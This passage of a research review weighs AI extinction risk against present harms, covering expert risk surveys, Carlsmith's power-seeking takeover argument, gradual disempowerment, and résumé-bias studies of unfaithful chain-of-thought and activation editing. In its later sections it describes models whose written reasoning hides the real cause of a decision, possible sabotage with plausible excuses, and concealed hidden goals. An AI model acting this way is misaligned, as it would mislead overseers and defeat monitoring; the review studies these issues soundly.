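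Despite this evidence, concern about extinction could still have drawn money away from work on present harms. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so the August 2023 awards may reflect decisions made before the pause letter. Almost everything connected with AI also grew after ChatGPT appeared, so an organisation could have received more money than before but less than it would have if nobody had been talking about extinction. A better test would track how the same funders divided their AI grants between the two fields over several years. The record so far is evidence only against the most pessimistic prediction, that money for present harms would disappear quickly.

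The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but has since said publicly that he was wrong. He doubts that it holds for either policy or public opinion. He thinks advocates of the two causes have often benefited from each other's work since the 2023 order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

More recent American policy fits the distraction argument better. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes a Trump administration executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models. The order followed reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed. According to the article, this is part of a wider pattern in which governments respond quickly to cybersecurity, misuse and national security but show much less urgency about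 fairness, accountability and labour.

This is a journalist's reading of priorities, and it does not show that one concern displaced the other. An administration with no interest in fairness rules would produce the same pattern even if nobody had ever warned of extinction. The danger that prompted the order was also not remote, since the model already existed. The narrower scope of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is even harder to judge, because it could mean that bias and privacy lost attention or only that someone else was covering them.

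### How experts rate the risks

Even if attention did move from one harm to another, whether that was a mistake would depend partly on how large each harm is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to judge the size of these harms. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's ratings and reasons. This one ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three rounds.

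For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for risks relevant to the dispute.

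| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Discrimination, toxic content, loss of privacy (each) | above 5% | 5% to 10% |

In the study, experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic measures, but put only five above 10%. Misalignment therefore falls in the same 5–10% range as discrimination, toxic content and loss of privacy. The five above 10% were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. People who worry about AI's present effects already emphasise at least the last two, so the experts' ranking does not divide neatly into remote catastrophes and everyday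 injustices.

The scale behind the 21.5% figure covered ten kinds of harm, any of which could reach the catastrophic level. That level included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses of $100 billion, oppression on a global scale, the global collapse of democracy or a global loss of privacy. The figure therefore does not mean a one-in-five chance of mass death. An expert could think deaths on that scale very unlikely and still give a high probability because of possible financial losses or damage to democracy.

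The study's threshold of $100 billion in losses is low compared with its threshold of a million deaths. One expert wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. If losses are added up over the study's five years, discrimination at that level would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died from it. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They also acknowledge that the kinds of harm grouped at each level may not be equally severe, since permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

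Forecasters who used a stricter definition gave far lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, where estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The definition explains part of the gap, but domain experts also tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. In GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, co-author Neil Thompson says that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks of this size as intolerable. His comparison would be fairer if the study's scale had counted only deaths.

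Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, with between 34 and 163 raters per risk. The figures for discrimination and weapons, for example, came from people with expertise in each subject, so a difference between two risks may partly reflect how worried each group of experts tends to be. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the percentages together could count the same harm twice.

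Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to choose up to three of the 24 risks as their main concerns, which avoided the problem of different raters. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at only 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). The experts did not converge on either catastrophic misuse or social harm. A foundation could not divide its budget from these answers alone, because it would need to know how much harm a fairness audit or a biosecurity test would prevent for the same money. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well any measure works or what it costs.

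## Arguments that everyday harms can lead to catastrophe

The experts in the Delphi study rated discrimination, loss of privacy and weapons as separate risks. Several researchers argue that these risks are connected, because harms AI already causes could contribute to a catastrophe later. If they are right, how much fairness and privacy work reduces catastrophic risk depends on how strongly each harm affects the later events that would lead to catastrophe.

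### How a risk factor changes the odds

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls such contributing conditions risk factors. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war itself, but the fighting could push governments to build or use nuclear and biological weapons.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply this idea to AI systems that already existed. They argue, as a hypothesis, that AI shifts the balance of power among governments, companies and citizens and damages the public information people need in a crisis. Either change, they suggest, could make it harder to contain a pandemic or avoid a nuclear war, even if AI never became more capable than it was in 2022.

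An invented example shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone releases an engineered disease and a 50% chance that the response then fails. If $h$ is the chance of the hazard and $f$ the chance that the response fails, the chance of catastrophe is

$$h \times f = 0.10 \times 0.50 = 5\%.$$

Now suppose that AI-generated falsehoods erode public trust and raise the chance of a failed response to 52%. The chance of catastrophe becomes $0.10 \times 0.52 = 5.2\%$. The two-point increase adds only 0.2 points to the chance of catastrophe because the response matters only if the disease appears.

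An increase of 0.2 percentage points could still be important. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that even a very unlikely catastrophe has an enormous expected loss if it would do enough damage. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, 0.2 points amounts to 16 million expected deaths. But the same reasoning applies to every other way of reducing the risk. A measure that cut the chance of a release from 10% to 9% would lower the total risk from 5% to 4.5%, a reduction more than twice as large as restoring public trust would achieve. Calling something a risk factor therefore doesn't show that reducing it is a good use of money.

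Some risk factors matter more than this one because they can act on several hazards at once. For example, a government that people distrust may handle every emergency badly. With five unrelated hazards, each with the odds above, raising the chance of failure from 50% to 52% increases the chance of at least one catastrophe from 22.6% to 23.4%.

Harms can also make one another worse. For example, governments might respond to protests against surveillance with more surveillance, which would provoke more protests. The damage could then be much larger than anyone would predict by studying each harm alone.

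Everyday harms also add more risk when nobody can repair them. If the original hazard recurred every decade for a century, a single rise in the failure chance from 50% to 52% would lift the total risk from 40.1% to 41.4%. If nobody could repair the damage and the failure chance instead rose by two points each decade, starting at 50%, the total would reach 45.6%. The strongest arguments therefore concern everyday harms that spread, compound or become impossible to reverse.

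### What a takeover argument needs

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a standard version of the argument that AI systems could take over. It has six premises about the period to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, using an accurate picture of what power over people would allow them to do.
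2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
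6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, and raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Researchers can check the premises about capability and incentives against real systems and markets as these develop. Permanent disempowerment has no precedent, so the case that it could happen rests on reasoning, mainly that power is useful for almost any objective and a system that plans well therefore has a reason to acquire it.

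None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions or depends on discrimination or loss of privacy. A country where every lending model was fair and no personal data ever leaked could still deploy a system that seeks power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as its own set of claims, and its argument also moves from capability to power-seeking to disempowerment without relying on either harm.

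Carlsmith also explains how this danger differs from ordinary technological damage. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the cleanup. A biased hiring program is like the contamination in this respect, because it may be hard to fix but does nothing to prevent the repair.

Everyday harms could still be risk factors for a takeover. A government that nobody trusts might respond too slowly to early signs of power-seeking, and a network of cameras would help any AI system that gained control of it. But these effects only change the odds of a takeover, which could happen without them.

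### Decisive and accumulative risk

AI might end civilisation without a takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), who also co-wrote the study of ethics and safety papers described earlier, distinguishes two kinds of catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as an attack by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative risk, many less severe disruptions weaken society over time, until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

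She illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are open to hackers, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't coordinate a response because nobody trusts what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

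The argument behind the story has four premises. The first is that AI causes many separate harms, the second that these harms make one another worse, the third that together they push society past the point where it can absorb shocks, and the fourth that the resulting collapse is permanent. The first premise is well supported for several of the harms. For the second, Kasirzadeh can point to known cases in other systems, such as a power station failure that spreads through an electrical grid. The last two are conjecture. She accepts that researchers still have to model these interactions and test the models against historical data.

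Some everyday harms also matter more than others in her story. The collapse begins with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a threat catastrophic-risk researchers already study, and distrust then prevents recovery. Discriminatory profiling is one of the background conditions, but no step in the collapse depends on it. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social harm has existential implications.

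She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a disease from one region disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports the claim that shocks spread, but it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most of the disrupted economies and supply chains recovered.

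### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI system plotted to seize power. It starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work to function. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century.

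If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that didn't. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss could also cause others, because companies that profited from replacing workers could use the money to gain political influence and block attempts to reverse the change.

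In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have little influence over the economy. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is still growing.

The figures on spending and wages support the claim that the economy now depends on people. Historians have also linked the growth of political rights to governments' need for taxes, soldiers and educated workers. The rest of the argument is prediction, because nobody yet knows whether AI will replace nearly all human labour, or whether governments would redistribute enough of the gains to preserve people's influence.

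*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual disempowerment as a form of accumulative risk because it has no single culprit or defining event. But its warning signs would differ from those of the collapse Kasirzadeh describes. Institutions would become visibly more fragile before that collapse, whereas the economy could look healthy throughout the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

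*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both arguments for describing a society moving towards disaster without serious opposition. People interpret new technologies, organise against them and change their course, so Jedlička expects some of the trends to stall or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect growing corporate power to defeat it, though they give no evidence for this. But Jedlička also thinks that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

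These arguments do not establish which present harms matter most. Three routes from present harms to catastrophe are specific enough to compare. They differ in how much evidence supports them and how many of their steps are unproven.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Surveillance is the everyday harm that could lead most directly to catastrophe. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent dystopia, so a repressive world government that could never fall would qualify, even without a pandemic or war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI surveillance makes such a government more likely.

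Substantial evidence supports the early steps. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who found AI surveillance in every major region, under governments ranging from closed autocracies to advanced democracies, and found that democracies with strong legal traditions often failed to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. Private companies extend the state's reach. For example, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments.

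Kasirzadeh adds cases of abuse in Europe, including a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups in Poland. She also cites a study that found more self-censorship where governments had introduced AI surveillance. That result is a correlation, but it suggests how surveillance could weaken opposition without any arrests.

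The final steps, in which a repressive government becomes global and permanent, remain conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues suggest one reason such a government might last. Even dictators have needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which has limited how badly they could treat everyone at once. If AI replaced people in these roles, a ruler could survive without much public support. Opponents would lose their main source of leverage, and surveillance would make them easier to find.

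Concentrated power could also make takeover more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn that governments and companies racing to lead in AI may neglect safety, and Carlsmith discusses competition as one reason people might deploy dangerous systems. These companies already have considerable power over governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

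This route makes a stronger case for privacy work as a way to reduce catastrophic risk than for most fairness work. A law that stops the police from tracking everyone by face recognition prevents a present harm and removes a tool that a future dictator could use. Making face recognition equally accurate for every group would leave that tool in place.

### AI systems that favour AI-written work

Gradual disempowerment would happen faster if AI systems preferred dealing with one another. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple form of this preference. Jan Kulveit, who was lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, co-wrote the paper.

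They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models then wrote competing versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human advertisement to a list of facts, and the models wrote new advertisements from that list, so that both versions described the same item. The models were then asked which product, paper or film to recommend. They saw each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first.

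Models might prefer AI-written descriptions only because AI writes better advertisements. To check this, the researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them which descriptions AI had written. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the AI-written description.

| Description | Written by | People chose it | Models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
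| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The difference is very large for products, moderate for papers and inconsistent for films. The human figures are also rough, because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of item, and they weren't real shoppers. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. In *Reply to Yu et al*, a response to a published commentary, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the human texts were real and that professionals had typically written the advertisements and abstracts. That makes it less likely that the AI versions won only because the human writing was careless.

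In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) tested whether each model favoured its own writing. Żatuchin, who is also affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, rebuilt the results from 21,828 choices and confirmed the published figures. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from each writer's general appeal and each chooser's general habits. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 4.6, so the true effect could be zero. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point preference but could easily have missed one of two or three points.

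The models therefore seem to favour AI prose in general, and there is no sign that they recognise and favour their own. A seller who writes without AI may not benefit if customers switch to a different AI assistant, but can avoid most of the penalty by asking almost any model to rewrite the advertisement. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing so a "gate tax", which would fall hardest on people who can't afford the best models.

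For AI models' bias against humans to contribute to disempowerment, it would have to persist in current models and affect a large share of real purchases and appointments. The lost income would also have to lead to a lasting loss of influence, even though people could respond by having AI write for them. Nobody has tested these steps. The argument is weaker than the one based on surveillance because there is no record of harm outside the laboratory. It is stronger than the one based on ordinary discrimination because the measured bias disadvantages humans as a group, as expected in gradual disempowerment.

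The finding may also be connected to familiar forms of bias. AI prose tends to lack signs of a writer's race, class or nationality, and Laurito and colleagues think models may penalise some of those signs in human writing. If so, reducing social bias would also reduce the preference for AI text, but they did not test this.

### Ordinary discrimination

Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023) make the most developed argument that biased decisions could lead to collapse, in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*. They begin with documented harms, such as mortgage systems that were 40% to 80% more likely to refuse applicants of colour than white applicants. Experiments have also found that models' decisions can be more biased than their training data.

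The next step is a feedback loop. If a sentencing program gives one group longer sentences, its members may find it harder to return to normal life and become more likely to reoffend. Their new offences enter the data for the next program, which then treats the group even more harshly. Bohdal and colleagues compare this to compound interest, with bias multiplying by a rate $\beta$ each time developers train a new model. If $\beta$ were 1.1, bias would be about 2.6 times as large after ten rounds. If $\beta$ were 1 or less, bias wouldn't grow.

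Bohdal and colleagues infer that $\beta$ is usually above 1 from studies that found models amplifying bias. But a model can amplify the bias in one dataset without bias continuing to grow for decades, because developers may change the data, courts may intervene, and companies may withdraw a product that attracts complaints. Bohdal and colleagues acknowledge this gap by calling for a new science of how bias changes over repeated rounds of training.

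In the next stage of the argument, groups protest against the discrimination they suffer in jobs, credit, health care and sentencing, but institutions have come to depend on the AI systems and can't easily remove them. Some protests turn violent, and climate change adds to the pressure. Bohdal and colleagues point to Syria, where researchers think a severe drought contributed to the 2011 uprising that became a civil war. They argue that civil wars in many countries at once could endanger civilisation.

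Injustice can contribute to revolt, as history shows. But that history does not show that biased AI would contribute much, since the French Revolution and the Arab Spring, which Bohdal and colleagues also cite, had other causes. Biased AI should be compared with the human decisions it replaces. If a biased lending model replaced equally prejudiced loan officers, it would continue an injustice without adding to the pressure for revolt. Moreover, Syria's war was a disaster for its people but did not bring down civilisation elsewhere.

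Ordinary discrimination is therefore the weakest of the three routes to catastrophe. The evidence for its first step is excellent, but more untested steps follow than in the other two routes. If each of five further steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, which is generous for some of them, the chance of all five happening would be about 3%.

### The case for acting on present harms anyway

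Discrimination is unacceptable even if its link to catastrophe is weak. A family denied a mortgage because of race has suffered an injustice that is just as serious if it never leads to a riot or a war. Bohdal and colleagues, who make the boldest claim about unfair AI, also say that both existing systems and future misaligned ones deserve significant attention.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make a similar argument about harms that build up through everyday chatbot use. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic answer might be acceptable, but months of them could leave the person more isolated, and testing one answer at a time would not reveal the problem. They argue that developers should not neglect a harm just because it is hard to see, but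 they present this one as a possibility to investigate and do not claim that such harms are as severe as extinction.

Defending fairness research mainly as protection against extinction could harm the field. Funders who accepted that defence would have reason to favour work on surveillance over work on biased mortgage lending, regardless of how many people each problem was hurting now. They would also have reason to stop funding fairness research if later evidence showed that its link to catastrophe was negligible.

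## Bias as a test of methods for inspecting and editing models

Research on bias can help catastrophic-risk researchers even if discrimination never leads to a catastrophe, because bias is a good test for some of their methods. They want to know when a model's written reasons differ from the real causes of its answer, and to correct a model by editing its internal computations. Both are hard to test because researchers usually don't know the real cause of an answer. With résumés, they can control the cause by showing a model the same résumé twice and changing only the applicant's name. If the model keeps favouring one kind of name across many résumés, the names caused the difference, whatever reasons the model wrote.

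A single changed decision is weak evidence of bias, because a model's output is partly random. Suppose researchers test 1,000 pairs and the decision changes in 100 of them, 70 times in favour of the woman's name and 30 times the man's. If names had no effect, the split should be close to 50–50, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such tests. The gap in interview rates is $(70-30)/1000$, or 4 percentage points.

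This test checks whether the same person would get the same answer under another name, so nobody has to decide who is qualified. The criteria of equal selection rates and equal error rates instead compare groups of different people.

### Written reasons that omit the real cause

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman drew attention to the problem in 2023. In a summary of their paper, *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Turpin wrote that clearly unfaithful explanations were very easy to find. Turpin argued that asking a model to explain itself does not make it transparent, because the process that produces the explanation is still a black box.

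In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example based on that work. They asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender. After the swap, one explanation praised the older candidate's life and work experience, although the model had usually preferred the younger candidate when the older one was a man.

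They turned this comparison into a measure of faithfulness. For each fact in a question, they estimated how much changing it alters the model's answers and how often the explanations cite it. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two. In the nurse example, gender strongly affects the answers but the explanations never cite it, which lowers the score. In a wider test on questions about social bias, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave explanations that left out the influence of their safety measures, so the omissions are not limited to prejudice.

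### A hiring test with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a much larger hiring test on four commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four openly available ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). They took 120 real IT résumés, dropped nine very long ones, and gave each of the rest names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. The models had to decide whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement about fairness.

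In the simplest version, the warnings seemed to work, with gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points in the open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta, General Motors or Palantir. In some versions they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps rose to as much as 12 points, averaged over the four warnings. Mistral's racial gap, for example, went from 2 points to 11.

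These gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's page praises diversity, so Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about it and reran the test, but the gaps stayed about the same.

Small changes to the prompt also had effects that were hard to predict. With the Meta text, three of the commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, then returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10%. A developer who tested only the version with reasoning would have called these models fair. Tests for dangerous behaviour have the same weakness if they look different from real use.

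Karvonen and Marks then looked for signs of the bias in the written reasoning. They searched it for words about race and gender and had GPT-4o read it, and neither method found any mention. They also looked closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason before answering, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name and pronouns changed its decision on 63 résumés, and it did not acknowledge race or gender in its reasoning for any of them.

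In one pair of résumés, "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker" had the same engineering degree and the same 20 years of experience, mostly in government and military work. The model wrote in both answers that the résumé's presentation needed polish. It concluded that Williams's core skills would transfer to a private company and that she deserved an interview, but that Baker's dated format and government background might keep him out of the top tier.

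Some of the 63 changes may be chance, but chance would not produce a consistent gap of 10 points. It is less clear whether a model's written reasoning would also fail to reveal more dangerous behavior. Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model can judge a résumé without working through it in writing, and so can add a plausible justification afterwards. A complicated plan, such as breaking out of a secure computer system, might require many written steps that a monitor could read. But some sabotage could be as simple as a hiring decision. For example, an AI research assistant could choose a weak experiment over a strong one and give a reasonable-sounding excuse.

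### Searching for biases nobody has named

Karvonen and Marks knew they were looking for race and gender bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that suggests what to look for. A language model reads 30 applications and lists traits that might influence a decision. For each trait, a model writes two versions of every application, one emphasising the trait and one removing it. The system then tests whether decisions change more often in one direction than the other. It discards any trait that the written reasoning cites in more than 30% of the changed decisions, which leaves the unstated biases.

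They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models had an unstated preference for women and five for applicants with Black-sounding names. The effects were only 3 to 5 points, possibly because these models always reasoned before answering. The system also found biases that researchers had not listed in advance. One model preferred applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job did not require it, and two gave more loans to people who wrote formally. Hiring audits, which some laws require, could miss preferences like these if they check only race and sex.

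To test how often the system works, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise a trait and either keep this secret or state it openly. The system found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. But it can only find biases that the first model suggests, and it cannot judge whether a preference is unfair.

Models also differ in how much they leave unsaid. GPT-4.1 mentioned one trait related to race in 6% of its ordinary answers, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. In loan decisions, Grok would note an applicant's background and call it irrelevant. The system counts such a denial as a mention, so it would miss a bias that a model brought up only to deny. Models are therefore not always silent about race and gender, but mentioning them does not prove that a model is being honest. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* tested five models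 and likewise found that bias in the reasoning was only moderately correlated with bias in the answer (below 0.6).

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs on questions unrelated to social bias. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes answer yes to both. They give a coherent argument each time, so at least one of the arguments must be a rationalisation.

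Other hiring tests have found biases in different directions. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from 100 résumés written for Singaporean jobs and added details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The 18 models tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for reasons sometimes widened the gaps, whereas it had temporarily removed them in the test with Meta's text.

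*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. The models were more likely to hire women, but most recommended paying them less. A method that equalises interview rates could leave that pay gap in place, so researchers would have to test each kind of decision separately.

### Editing race and gender out of a model's activations

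Because warnings in the prompt had failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal computations of the four open models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Activations differ slightly between texts about Black and White applicants, and between texts about men and women. Karvonen and Marks found the parts of the activation that carry these differences and set each part to the same value for every applicant.

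Karvonen and Marks first ran the model on short, artificial decision scenarios that mention people from each group. At each layer, they averaged the activations for the two groups separately, giving $\mathbf{r}_+$ and $\mathbf{r}_-$. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by how much it normally varies, so that a few very large numbers would not dominate. They then scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $\mathbf{u}$ that runs from one group towards the other.

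The projection of an activation onto $\mathbf{u}$, written $\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u} \rangle$, measures how far the activation lies along that direction. The target value is halfway between the projections of the two averages:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle \mathbf{r}_+, \mathbf{u} \rangle + \langle \mathbf{r}_-, \mathbf{u} \rangle\right).$$

Whenever the model processes a résumé, the edit replaces each activation $\mathbf{v}$ with

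$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \left(\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u} \rangle - b\right)\mathbf{u}.$$

If the averages have projections of 3 and 1, then $b = 2$. An activation at 3 moves down to 2, and an activation at 1 moves up to 2. The part of the activation orthogonal to $\mathbf{u}$ stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every layer and for every word.

They chose the midpoint because setting the projection to zero damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. In the example, the midpoint is a more ordinary value for the model than zero, which lies outside the range between the two groups and so rarely occurs.

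The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names, which instead listed membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White university of similar standing (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that preference even though the scenarios used to build it did not involve colleges. The success of an edit aimed at race suggests that the models were inferring race from the college, although a college also signals prestige and region.

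To measure the edit's side effects, they gave each model MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, before and after the edit. They also recorded the share of all candidates each model accepted in the realistic hiring test.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
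| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss in general ability was negligible for Mistral and Gemma-2 but reached 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma-3 model. That model's acceptance rate also rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that could explain at most 12 points of this rise. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group would lift the average by 6 points, and doing so for both race and gender would lift it by at most 12. The edit must therefore also have made the model less selective in general, which a fairness audit that measured only the gap would not detect.

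The method also requires access to a model's internal activations, so Karvonen and Marks could not try it on the commercial models. They tested only two racial groups and two genders, and they compared the edit with prompts but not with further training. Still, the edit reduced bias that four written warnings had not removed, which makes it one of the clearer practical successes of interpretability research.

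### Removing a shortcut without labelled pairs

This edit needs examples that researchers have already sorted by race or gender. Samuel Marks had earlier worked on a method that needs less information, described in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). The paper tests the method on a program that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. In the training biographies, every nurse was a woman and every professor was a man, so the program could learn to recognise gender instead of profession. Both rules produced the right answers, so nothing in the data showed that using gender was a mistake.

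The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of simpler features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Other researchers have used such features to study toxic text and misalignment. Marks and colleagues traced which features affected the program's guesses and read the text that activated each one. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies, so they switched it off. Another responded to words about nursing, including the abbreviation "RN", so they had no reason to remove it.

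*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method that gets similar accuracy on the same task with fewer features and much less computing time. After the edit, guessing gender from the program's answers is only about as accurate as tossing a coin. But a person still has to decide which features are about gender.

The method needs someone who can look at a feature and recognise that the model should not use it, though it does not need a set of biographies in which gender and profession are uncorrelated. Most people can see that a feature for female pronouns should not affect a judgement about someone's profession. Recognising such features may be harder in work on catastrophic risk, because a feature that formed part of a hidden plan might look like ordinary knowledge about computers or politics.

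### Looking for a secret or a hidden goal

The gender edit depends on knowing what to remove. Researchers can write thousands of scenarios about men and women without knowing whether a model is biased, but they cannot write equivalent examples for an unknown goal, because sorting a model's activations into "pursuing the hidden goal" and "not pursuing it" requires already knowing the goal. A model may also conceal a goal, whereas nobody had trained the hiring models to hide their bias.

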